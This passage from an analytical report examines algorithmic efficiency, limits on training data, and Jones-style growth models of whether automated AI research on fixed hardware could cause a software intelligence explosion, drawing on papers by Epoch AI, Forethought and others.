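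The researchers first experimented with a small Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. They changed one component at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a given loss. Most changes raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the improvements together, including the Transformer design itself, gave a 7.9-fold efficiency gain over an LSTM, the older type of network that Transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold gain, so the improvements partly overlap.

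Next they trained networks of different sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to 29 million for Transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. Undoing the improvements made to Transformers since 2017 hardly changed how quickly the loss fell as compute grew, but going back to an LSTM changed it a great deal. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly poor loss and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending both curves to the compute levels of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

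An example shows why this matters for a fixed stock of chips. Suppose the reducible part of the loss falls as 1 / T^0.075 with the old method and as 1 / T^0.1 with the new one. A run of the new method with compute T then matches a run of the old method with compute proportional to T^(4/3). Using ten times the chips with the new method has the same effect as using 21.5 times the compute with the old one, so A measured against the old method rises 2.15-fold without any new invention. The compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, A would appear to grow by 60 percent a year, even if the new method were the only discovery and had been made years earlier.

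Gundlach and colleagues get almost the same figure, 63 percent a year, when they compare LSTMs with a series of modern models of increasing size. The modern models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parts for each token. When the same series is compared with an ordinary Transformer, its advantage stays at twofold, so there is no annual growth.

They then added up the gains at the compute levels of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations:

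| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Does the gain grow with compute? |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352-fold | Yes |
| Better balance of parameters and text (the Chinchilla correction) | 3.7-fold | Yes |
| Everything else they could account for | 2.6-fold | Little or not at all |
| Total | 3,360-fold | Mostly |

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88 percent of the total efficiency gain in logarithmic terms. At 10¹⁶ operations, efficiency might have improved only about 20-fold over the whole period, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give over ten years.

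The figure of 352 is uncertain because it extends a curve by five orders of magnitude from LSTM experiments that, according to Epoch AI, stopped below 10¹⁷ operations. A slightly different slope would change it considerably. Ho and colleagues assumed that the Transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every scale, and estimated its advantage at only about 7-fold, with a range from 3 to 46. An older direct comparison on a translation task found a 61-fold advantage, which is close to Gundlach and colleagues' 77-fold for 2017. The evidence that the gain grows with compute is therefore fairly good for small models and indirect for large ones. The share of the total that comes from the two changes is less uncertain than their exact size, since they still supply most of it when the difference between the slopes is a quarter larger or smaller.

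The study also stops in 2023 and contains no experiments on training data. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) fills part of that gap by combining public model designs with public text datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of improvements in data were equivalent to a 12-fold increase in compute, and six years of improvements in models were equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase. The gains were mostly independent, so their combined effect was about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

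That rate is perhaps the closest thing to a direct measurement of progress on fixed hardware. Over three years, it would multiply effective compute by 6.7 instead of 27. The rate could be too low for a leading company, which has private methods and data as well as public ones. It could also be too high, because careful selection of text may help small models more than large ones, as Patel and Han suspect.

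### When more efficiency stops helping

An extreme case shows what is at stake. Suppose that capability, C, is

C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two numbers. Efficiency then multiplies compute as usual, but only up to the level of T. With T fixed at 100:

| A | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

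Raising A from 10 to 100 makes C ten times larger under both formulas. Raising A from 100 to 1,000 leaves C unchanged under the second formula, and further research would not help, though more chips would. With A at 1,000, doubling T to 200 raises C to 40,000, because the new chips also make unused ideas usable.

The two formulas give the same result as long as A is no greater than T. If chips and ideas have always grown together, a researcher could fit A × T perfectly to every model ever trained and still be wrong about what happens once the stock of chips stops growing. Nobody knows at what point A would overtake T, since they have no common unit. The real relationship is surely less abrupt, because some methods work at every scale.

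Researchers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because compute was growing. With compute quadrupling every year, a technique that helped only at the current scale would soon have been useless. If so, past algorithmic progress reflects what developers wanted while compute was growing, and they would look for different methods if their stock of chips were fixed.

The reply is persuasive for research that makes large runs possible, such as work on preventing unstable training or getting around memory limits. Patel and Han argue that much research on model design has been of this kind. With fixed chips, the people doing it could turn to something else. The reply is weaker for methods that help equally at every scale. A technique that halves the compute needed for any model was just as valuable while compute was growing, so researchers already had good reason to look for it.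 Epoch AI makes a similar point in its essay, asking why nobody has found more such methods if they are easy to find, though it allows that automated researchers might succeed.

Experience so far counts against the extreme case. According to the essay, capabilities improved in one year without much growth in training compute, and the Claude models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations are another example. Better data and post-training probably explain more of this progress than new network designs do.

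How much scale dependence matters also depends on how a company measures its progress. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the new model with the 2025 methods would take 10²⁶ operations, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3-fold. To measure the gain on fixed compute, it should instead run the new methods with 10²⁵ operations. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5-fold. The correction lowers the growth rate by about a quarter.

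Davidson expects the real correction to be small, because he guesses that companies compare their methods every few months, when compute has had little time to grow. A comparison with last year's methods also correctly attributes to the chips any gain that older discoveries get from a larger run. His view is consistent with the results of Gundlach and colleagues, who measured against a type of network that developers had abandoned years before. Long-run public estimates such as the 22,000-fold figure are therefore a poor guide to progress on fixed chips, but a company's internal figures could be a good one, and Davidson asks companies to publish them.

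### Why chips and efficiency may have grown together

Ho and colleagues estimate that training compute grew about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023, while A grew 22,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, chips account for a little under 60 percent of the growth in effective compute and better methods for the rest. Other fields show comparable splits. In one experiment they describe, 2019 programs for solving logic puzzles solved about as many problems on 1999 computers as programs from the early 2000s did on 2019 computers. Over roughly the same two decades, better algorithms sped up two kinds of optimisation software 9-fold and 50-fold, while hardware contributed a 20-fold speedup.

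One possible explanation is that larger computers make it possible to discover certain ideas. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that raises efficiency 2-fold at 10¹⁵ operations and 1,000-fold at 10²⁵. A researcher who could run only small experiments might well discard it. The Chinchilla correction may be a real example. It came only in 2022, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this was partly because the mistake made little difference until training runs became very large. If most improvements are like this, a freeze on chips would soon slow the growth of A, too.

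But chips and efficiency could also grow together because the same budget pays for both. Suppose a company's budget grows at rate g and the company spends constant shares of it on chips and on research. At constant chip prices, T also grows at rate g. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, A can keep growing steadily only while research effort grows. A then grows at rate r × g, where r is the number of doublings of A that one doubling of research effort yields in the long run. If r is close to 1, A and T grow at nearly the same rate even though neither depends on the other. In that case, a shortage of chips might make A grow faster for a while, as companies moved the money they couldn't spend on chips into research.

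Researchers also need chips to run the experiments that produce better methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among those that took significant resources to develop, the compute required doubled every year. A fixed stock of chips would quickly fall behind that trend, but Barnett's analysis suggests that a cap on compute alone would probably not slow innovation dramatically. That result is hard to reconcile with the extreme case in which progress stops altogether.

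## How far a fixed stock of training data can be stretched

In the scaling law, a fixed amount of text (D) puts a floor under the loss that no amount of compute can lower:

floor = ℓ₀ + b / D^v

Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. With the refitted constants, the data penalty for that much text is 0.032, which puts the floor on loss at 1.849.

The best-sized network for 15 trillion tokens has about 750 billion parameters and a loss of 1.885. Unlimited compute would lower the loss to the floor for that amount of data, removing slightly over half of the avoidable loss (the part above ℓ₀). Ten times the compute achieves 55 percent of that reduction, but 90 percent takes about 750 times the compute. A developer who is short of text will therefore probably stop long before the floor.

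The floor's accuracy also depends on the formula. Bryant's *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the formula can't represent overfitting, in which a large network memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. The formula also doesn't distinguish fresh text from text the network has already seen. Overfitting can keep real models above the floor, and better training methods can lower the floor.

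### The stock of human text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated how much text people have written and put online. Their first version expected developers to exhaust high-quality English text by 2024, according to *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. A revision in 2024 gave these estimates:

| Stock of text | Trillions of tokens | 95 percent interval |
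|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| All web pages that search engines index | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| The whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |

Much of the text on the indexed web is too low in quality to be useful for training. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use 10 to 40 percent of web text, after removing duplicates, without hurting performance. They also counted each token several times, because developers can train on it more than once. For example, keeping a fifth of the indexed web and counting it four times gives 408 trillion tokens, close to the "effective stock" of about 400 trillion in their forecast. Without repetition, the usable text is closer to 100 trillion tokens.

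The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. If that growth continued, a single training run would use the whole effective stock in about 2028, with a likely range of 2026 to 2032, and would take about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. Developers who train small networks on extra text would reach that point about a year earlier.

Errors in estimating the stock have a limited effect on when it runs out. With demand growing 2.4-fold a year, doubling the stock delays that date by less than ten months. Adding private messages and closed platforms would delay it by about a year and a half. Paying people to write more would hardly help. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

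It is now late 2026, the early end of the range. Leading companies rarely publish the size of their training sets, but training compute gives a rough check. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁶ operations uses about 18 trillion tokens, and a run the size of Grok 4's would use about 41 trillion, a tenth of the effective stock. Five times as many tokens per parameter would raise both figures 2.2-fold. If compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4 onwards, runs would reach 5 × 10²⁸ operations in the first half of 2028, so the median date still looks reasonable for a developer who stays on the old trend. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) also expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly to sustain the current pace of progress after 2028.

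The estimate of the stock of training data has held up better than the assumption about demand for it. A developer that can stay at the frontier with training runs below 10²⁶ operations, as Anthropic mostly has in 2026, does not urgently need another 300 trillion tokens.

### Repeating the text

The cheapest way to stretch text is to train on it more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* assumes that each pass over a token is worth a little less than the pass before. If the value falls by a fraction δ each time, x passes over D tokens are worth as much as

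D × [1 + (1 − δ) + (1 − δ)² + … + (1 − δ)^(x−1)]

fresh tokens. A smoother formula gives nearly the same result:

effective data = D × [1 + c × (1 − e^(−(x−1)/c))]

where c = (1 − δ) / δ. As x grows, the exponential term vanishes and effective data levels off at D × (1 + c). A fit to 182 training runs gave c = 15.39, which means that each repetition loses about 6 percent of its value. (The paper's main text puts this loss at 1 − 1/c, or about 94 percent, but that is a slip, as the derivation in its appendix shows.)

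For four passes, (x − 1)/c is 0.195 and the exponential term is 0.823, so the text is worth 1 + 15.39 × 0.177, or about 3.7 times its size. For sixteen passes the exponential term is 0.377 and the text is worth about 10.6 times its size. The original series gives 3.6 and 10.4, so the smoother formula is close enough. Applied to Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, it gives:

| Passes | Multiple of the original text | Effective data, trillions of tokens | Floor under the loss |
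|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15 | 1.849 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 56 | 1.837 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 159 | 1.831 |
| Unlimited | 16.4 | 246 | 1.829 |

These floors assume that a larger network always helps. The paper's full formula also discounts parameters beyond the best size for the text, so that no network counts as more than 6.3 times that size. With this discount, the loss for unlimited passes and an unlimited network is about 1.847, only slightly below the one-pass floor.

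There is good evidence that training data can be reused for a few passes with little loss in performance. The researchers trained one network of 8.7 billion parameters on 178 billion fresh tokens and another of the same size on four passes over 44 billion tokens. The second network's final loss was only 0.5 percent higher. With many more passes, some networks got worse as training went on. The formula cannot represent this, and the researchers left such runs out of the fit.

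Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put the damage into the formula. They trained hundreds of networks for up to 16 passes and found that repeated text keeps reducing the data penalty but adds a separate penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, this extra penalty is

P × (x − 1) × N / D

where P is a fitted constant. It grows with every repetition, and it is worse for a large network with little text. Past a certain compute budget, a developer therefore does better with a larger network and fewer passes. To test this, the team trained the networks that each formula recommended for 500 million tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. The older formula called for 950 million parameters and seven passes, the new one for 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The second network did better, with a perplexity (a measure of how uncertain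 it is about the next token) of 17.7 against 19.3.

Large networks may also gain less from repetition even when they don't overfit. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) lets c vary with the size of the network and the amount of text per parameter, using a formula fitted on networks of 14 million to 600 million parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, the formula gives c = 4.0 for the largest of these networks, so repetition can make its training text worth at most five times as much. For a network the size of Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, c would be below 0.6, and repetition could make the text worth at most about 1.6 times as much.

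If that is right, the effective stock of text is much smaller for leading models, and developers would exhaust it about a year sooner. But Chinchilla is more than 100 times larger than any network used to fit the formula, and the formula seems to overestimate the rise in loss where it can be checked. For the network with 8.7 billion parameters, it predicts that four passes would raise the loss by about 2 percent, while the measured rise was 0.5 percent, though on different text. The four-pass rule is probably safe for networks of that size, but nobody has published a comparable test on networks 100 times larger.

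### Spending compute to save data

Ordinary training methods suit developers who have plenty of text and want to save compute. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) looked for methods that suit the opposite case, with only 200 million tokens of web text but no limit on compute.

With the usual settings, more passes over the data and larger networks eventually made the loss rise. A network of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. The researchers then increased weight decay, a setting that discourages memorising by pulling the parameters towards zero during training. The best value for the largest networks was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, larger networks always did better, and the fitted curve levelled off at a loss of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the usual method.

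Next they trained several networks from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. Such a group, called an ensemble, can do better than one large network because each member picks up somewhat different patterns. The fitted loss for an unlimited number of networks of unlimited size is 3.17. The usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match that loss, and 2.29 times as much to match weight decay alone. Both multiples come from extending curves to infinity, but the best ensemble the team trained, five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each, already did as well as the usual method would with 3.75 times as much text.

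This large saving in data requires a lot of compute. By a rough count, that ensemble used 10,000 times the operations of a single pass with the best-sized network, so the method helps only developers who have spare chips and too little text. If the need for data grows 2.4-fold a year, a 5.17-fold saving covers a little under two years of growth.

Running an ensemble would also take a lot of compute, since every member has to process every request. Distillation solves most of this problem. The team trained a single 300-million-parameter network on the output of eight such networks, and this network kept 83 percent of their advantage.

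Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, trained a network of 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens. They built an ensemble by saving a copy of the network after every second pass through the data, rather than training each member from scratch. After each save, they raised the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, to push the network away from its current solution. After the first few copies, each new one also learned from the predictions of the one before. They used a separate sample of text to set the weight of each copy. With 256 passes in total, this method reduced the data needed by a factor of about 12, compared with about 10 for an ordinary ensemble. With 960 passes, nearly four times the compute, the factor rose only to 12.9.

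The factor of 12.9 isn't directly comparable with 5.17, because the two teams started from different baselines. More importantly, these results may not carry over to leading models. Kim and colleagues found similar savings when they repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and they predict from their curves that the savings will persist with more text. But Llama 3's training set is more than 9,000 times larger than the largest they tested.

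The savings may be useful sooner in narrow fields where good text is already scarce. Kim and colleagues continued training an existing model on 4 billion tokens of mathematics. An ensemble of eight such models scored slightly higher on mathematics tests than a model trained on 73 billion tokens with another team's recipe. They report this as a 17.5-fold saving in data, but part of it came from better settings. Reducing the batch size (the amount of text the model processes between adjustments) alone raised the average score from 30.6 to 34.5 percent, over a third of the total improvement.

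### Synthetic text

Developers can also have a model write new data, and this synthetic text is already a normal part of training. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a training set that mixes natural text with augmented web pages and with problems and solutions generated from scratch. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on 10.6 trillion tokens, which include synthetic code reviews, explanations and translations between programming languages.

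Models can generate plenty of text for training. According to Villalobos and colleagues, OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. But a model can't reliably add facts that were missing from its own training data. Villalobos and colleagues also cite evidence that models trained repeatedly on other models' output become more uniform and less realistic, though mixing in human text reduces the problem.

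Rewriting existing documents avoids some of this. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), an outside model rewrote each document in 200 million tokens of web text up to 32 times. The rewrites reduced the data needed by a factor of 1.48, and the gain had nearly levelled off by 32 rewrites per document. The reduction was a factor of 1.80 when the outside model instead wrote explanations linking each part of a document to the next, which the researchers inserted into the original.

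The outside model, Llama 3.1 8B, was trained on far more than 200 million tokens, so some of the saving may come from that extra training. The researchers argue that this doesn't explain all of it, and their earlier study supports them. In that study, a model with 300 million parameters generated text from what it had learned. A fresh model of the same size, trained on both that text and the original, did better than the first. The second model had no new information, so it must have learned more from the same text.

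It is less clear how well rewriting works for large models. Qin and colleagues found that it beat plain repetition only for small networks with little text, and their formula predicts that it stops helping at about 7 billion parameters. However, they did the rewriting with a model of only 1.7 billion parameters, and a leading company would use a much better one. Synthetic data also seems to remain useful through more repetition than web text. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) notes that the developers of Microsoft's Phi-4 reported gains from up to 12 passes over synthetic data.

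### Checkable tasks, experts and users

Synthetic data is most useful when something other than a model can check it. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at each task, relies on such checks. A computer can run a program or check a proof, so developers can generate huge numbers of tasks in coding and mathematics. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, learned from games against itself, and the rules determined the winner.

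The supply of good tasks and reliable checks limits how much useful training data a model can generate by attempting tasks. If a model always solves a task, or never does, every attempt gets the same score and the model learns little, so developers need harder tasks as their models improve. They also need inference compute for all the attempts, so a shortage of chips reduces the amount of data they can produce.

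Chan and colleagues see the speed and cost of feedback as the main difference between fields. AI research has an advantage because an AI agent can change a training program, run it and measure the result. Progress in biology may depend on real experiments, which are slower, more expensive and noisier. Many other kinds of work, such as judging a business strategy, have no automatic test. A developer could therefore have more coding data than it can use and far too little biology data.

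Expert demonstrations can fill some of these gaps. A company can pay a doctor or lawyer to work through a case, then train a model on the result. This is worthwhile for small amounts of valuable data, but wages make it far too expensive as a replacement for web text. Chan and colleagues also note that people may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for a model that has surpassed them.

Data from users is more plentiful. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging services each hold roughly a quadrillion tokens. They doubt that developers could use much of it, because it is probably lower in quality than web pages, several rival companies control it, and training on private messages would gravely violate privacy. AI companies can more easily collect conversations with their own systems. These are most informative in fields where people already use AI heavily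 and can tell whether an answer worked, as programmers usually can, whereas a patient may be satisfied with bad medical advice.

### Better methods or better data

Effective data can also grow because researchers find better ways to learn from the same text. In the preferred model of Ho and colleagues, almost all gains in efficiency take this form. When they split the improvement between pairs of well-known models into its causes, the share from using parameters more efficiently was almost always zero. If effective data grows 2.7-fold a year on a fixed stock of text, it outpaces the 2.4-fold growth in demand, and developers never run out. Cunningham and colleagues draw the same implication.

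The researcher Beren Millidge argued in August 2025 that most of what looks like algorithmic progress actually comes from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite him among those who think a lack of good data could hold progress back.

The two claims seem to conflict, but the same statistics fit both. Ho and colleagues say their model shows only that newer language models reach a given loss with fewer tokens, and can't separate better data from better use of data. That distinction matters a great deal when the stock is fixed. Suppose a developer keeps only the best tenth of its text, and each remaining token is worth three average ones. If the developer can afford to train on only a small part of the web, it gains a factor of three. But if it would otherwise have used all the text, the filtered text is worth only 0.3 times the full stock. The statistics would show a threefold gain in data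 efficiency in both cases.

The direct evidence supports Millidge's view of where past gains came from. In Patel and Han's experiments, better public datasets account for about two thirds of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, and better model designs for the rest. But those small runs needed only around 6 billion tokens, so the datasets could be extremely selective without running short, which isn't possible for a developer who needs 100 trillion tokens. Anyone trying to use the whole web would therefore lose some of the past gains.

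This doesn't prove that data will stop progress. Developers had little reason to look for methods that need less text while text was plentiful, and the experiments with ensembles suggest that such methods exist. Developers can also get some better data by generating and checking new examples, which doesn't use up the stock. But Ho and colleagues' estimate is a weak reason to expect effective data to keep growing 2.7-fold a year from a fixed stock of text, because part of the growth they measured came from choosing better text.

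### When using AI produces more data

The stock of data may grow, because using AI creates data. Cunningham and colleagues describe a model by Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2025) in which better AI raises economic output, the extra activity generates more data, and the data improves AI again. Output here can be that of a whole economy or the revenue of a single company, which can collect data from its customers or use the revenue to buy data.

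A simple version shows when this loop can sustain itself. Suppose capability is C = D^s and the use of AI is C^w, where s and w are elasticities. If new data arrives in proportion to use, then

dD/dt = k × D^(s×w)

This is the growth equation with p = s × w. If one percent more data raises capability by 0.3 percent, and one percent more capability raises use by one percent, p is 0.3. The stock of data keeps growing, but its growth rate falls. The loop would accelerate on its own only if one percent more capability raised use by more than 3.3 percent.

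A weak loop can still matter when combined with others. In Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration, the strengths of the separate loops must add up to more than 1. If a data loop had a strength of 0.3, the remaining loops would need to total more than 0.7.

Their condition assumes that one percent more output brings in one percent more new data. That probably overstates the gain in user data, because the millionth person to ask about a common programming error adds almost nothing. If one percent more use brought in only half a percent more useful data, the strength of the loop would fall from 0.3 to 0.15. Cunningham and colleagues list the response of capability to data among the elasticities researchers still have to estimate. They leave the economic loops out of their own calibration, partly for simplicity and partly because these loops are slower, since people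 have to adopt a new product and use it for a while before the next model can learn from what they did.

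## AI research that improves its own researchers on fixed hardware

A developer that uses AI for its own research can put each improved model to work on the next one almost at once, without waiting for customers. If the developer gets no new chips, each gain in algorithmic efficiency still lets its existing chips run more AI researchers, but it also leaves fewer easy improvements to find. Most of the recent attempts to work out which effect is stronger start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, in work on economic growth.

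### The Jones equation

Jones's equation gives the rate at which algorithms improve:

dA/dt = k × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here k is a constant and L is research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well people can work in parallel. Economists usually assume that it is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.75, 16 times as many researchers make progress eight times as fast. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas become to find. Its effect is easier to see in the growth rate of A:

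growth rate of A = k × L^λ / A^β

With a constant number of researchers, the growth rate falls as A rises, halving every time A quadruples if β is 0.5. Ord points out that a fixed population can't sustain even exponential progress in this model. Jones explained the steady growth of technology by noting that the population had grown too.

For A to grow at a constant rate, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, which means that

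λ × growth rate of L = β × growth rate of A

So A grows λ/β times as fast as research labour, L. This ratio, r, is called the returns to research, and it is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of L. If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, r is 1.5, so A doubles every eight months when research labour doubles every year. Researchers can estimate r from historical data by dividing the growth rate of A by that of L, provided both have been steady for a while. Estimating λ and β separately is much harder.

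### Replacing people with AI

Now suppose that AI can do all of the research as well as people can. The amount of research labour then depends on the inference compute used for research, K, and on how little compute each AI researcher needs. If that requirement halves whenever A doubles, then L = K × A, in suitable units. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = k × K^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

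With K fixed, this is the growth equation dA/dt = k × A^p with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if p is above 1, which requires λ to exceed β, or r to exceed 1. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1 + λ − β. His condition is also that r exceeds 1, and it amounts to the same thing.)

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes only 1.5 times as many (2, 3, 4.5), the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total. Progress stays at a constant speed if each doubling takes twice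 as many papers as the last, because there are also twice as many researchers to write them. In the long run, the slowing case corresponds to an r of 0.63 and the accelerating case to an r of 1.71.

The step L = K × A assumes that the compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run one fall at the same rate, which may not be true. A measures training efficiency, while the number of AI researchers depends on how efficiently models run. Forethought cites an informal analysis in which the amount of text a dollar buys from language models of equal quality doubled about every 3.6 months, compared with about eight months for training efficiency. Cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins explain part of the difference.

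A developer can also use better training methods to make its models more capable instead of cheaper. Chan and colleagues show that the equation still holds then if effective research labour rises in proportion to the gain in training efficiency, but they call this assumption potentially questionable. Ord objects that a model of this kind describes an explosion in efficiency or labour, not in intelligence. He considers the model something of a lower bound, since developers could pursue both kinds of improvement and would presumably choose the best mixture.

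The feedback is weaker while people still do part of the work. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write research labour as the sum of human and AI labour. If AI supplies a tenth of the total, doubling its efficiency raises the total by only a tenth. With an r of 1.5, progress would accelerate only once AI supplied two thirds of the labour.

The AI workforce could become very large, however. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million if the estimate of tokens per working day is off by a factor of ten. This assumes that expert-level models will need no more compute to run than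 today's models. Leading companies employ only thousands of human researchers, so research could speed up a great deal when AI takes over, even if r is below 1 and progress slows again afterwards. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* estimates the size of this effect.

Jones's equation probably exaggerates the jump. With λ at 0.75, it implies that 10,000 times as much labour makes research 1,000 times as fast. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls such extrapolation implausible, because people or machines can do only so much useful research at the same time.

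### Adding experiments

Researchers also need experimental compute, E. A simple way to include it is to define research effort, R, as a weighted product:

R = E^(1−a) × L^a

Here a is the weight on labour (different from the a in the scaling law), and R replaces L in Jones's equation. The formula lets extra labour partly make up for a shortage of experiments. Other assumptions about how well labour and experiments can replace each other lead to very different results.

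A company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide it between running AI researchers and running experiments. Under this formula, the best split gives a fraction a of the chips to the researchers and the rest to experiments, however efficient the researchers become. So E and K stay constant, L grows in proportion to A, and R grows in proportion to A^a. Growth accelerates only if a × r is above 1.

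For example, suppose r is 1.5 and a is one third. When A doubles, the company has twice as many AI researchers but the same number of experiments, and R rises by only 26 percent. The combined return is 0.5, so progress slows. The initial jump in speed is also much smaller. With λ at 0.75, a 10,000-fold increase in labour now makes research only 10 times as fast.

But better methods might make experiments cheaper as well. If an experiment that needed 1,000 chips needs only 500 after A has doubled, the company can run twice as many. Both inputs to R then double, the combined return is 1.5, and progress accelerates. There are also cases in between. If the number of useful experiments grows in proportion to A^h, the combined return is r × (a + (1−a) × h):

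| How the number of useful experiments responds to A | h | Combined return | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 0 | 0.5 | 1.19 |
| It grows with the square root of A | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| It grows in proportion to A | 1 | 1.5 | 0.84 |

(The last column uses λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5.) To keep progress from slowing, each doubling of A has to cut the compute needed for a useful experiment by at least 29 percent. If experiments keep needing the same amount of compute, each doubling of A must at least quadruple effective research labour. That might happen if new models were much better researchers than their predecessors and also needed less compute to run.

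### Do experiments get cheaper?

Forethought argues that better algorithms would let researchers run larger experiments on the same hardware. If algorithms improved so much that a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale.

Whitfill and Wu consider a serious objection to this argument. Researchers who want to improve the best models may have to test their ideas on models nearly as large, in which case the number of useful experiments is

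number of near-frontier experiments = x × E / T

where x reflects how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. Better algorithms raise the effective compute of experiments and of training runs by the same factor, which cancels out. A company with three times as much experimental compute as training compute can run three full-sized experiments. After A doubles it can still run only three, because the model it wants to improve is now twice as large in terms of effective compute. So h is 0 and the combined return in the example is 0.5.

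The two arguments are about different experiments. An experiment on a model of fixed quality, such as GPT-3, takes less compute as A rises, but an experiment at a fixed fraction of the frontier does not, as long as the company puts all its efficiency gains into more capable models. The company could use some of the gains to shrink its training runs and free chips for experiments, but its models would then improve more slowly for a given gain in A.

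Better extrapolation from small runs could also ease the hardware limit. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs with less than a thousandth of its training compute. If researchers could rely on such runs for everything, x would be 1,000. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a constant x, however large, doesn't affect whether growth accelerates. It makes research faster at every level of A but doesn't make it speed up as A rises. In the example, x would have to grow at least as fast as the square root of A, or about 32-fold for every 1,000-fold gain in efficiency. AI researchers might achieve this for a while by designing better experiments, but they will probably never be able to predict everything about large runs from small ones.

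Historical evidence suggests something in between. In Barnett's study, the compute used to develop compute-intensive innovations doubled every year, so useful experiments grew, but much more slowly than the largest training runs. This is weak evidence about h, because the sample was small and developers could run ever larger experiments at the time. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed and say more data is needed to settle the question.

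### Estimates from whole research fields

Most estimates of r compare the growth of efficiency in a field with the growth in the number of people working in it. Forethought collected several, mostly from Epoch AI:

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
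| Linear programming, a kind of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

The estimate for image recognition ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, and Forethought considers it more relevant to leading AI systems than the estimates for other specific fields. The estimate for algorithms in general is very rough. The median class of algorithm became 28 percent more efficient each year on large problems, while the numbers of programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7 percent a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an estimate of 4, but most programmers do not design new algorithms, so growth in their numbers may be a poor measure of growth in research on algorithms.

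Forethought then adjusts for gains that these estimates leave out. It suggests that post-training and other improvements to finished models could raise r by up to a factor of two, and that new capabilities could do so again. Its best guess is an r of 1 to 4 with growing hardware and 0.5 to 2 with fixed hardware. It lowers the range for fixed hardware because researchers need to run experiments and because developers found some methods only by having more compute every year. These adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and they matter a great deal because the fixed-hardware range is centred on 1 on a logarithmic scale.

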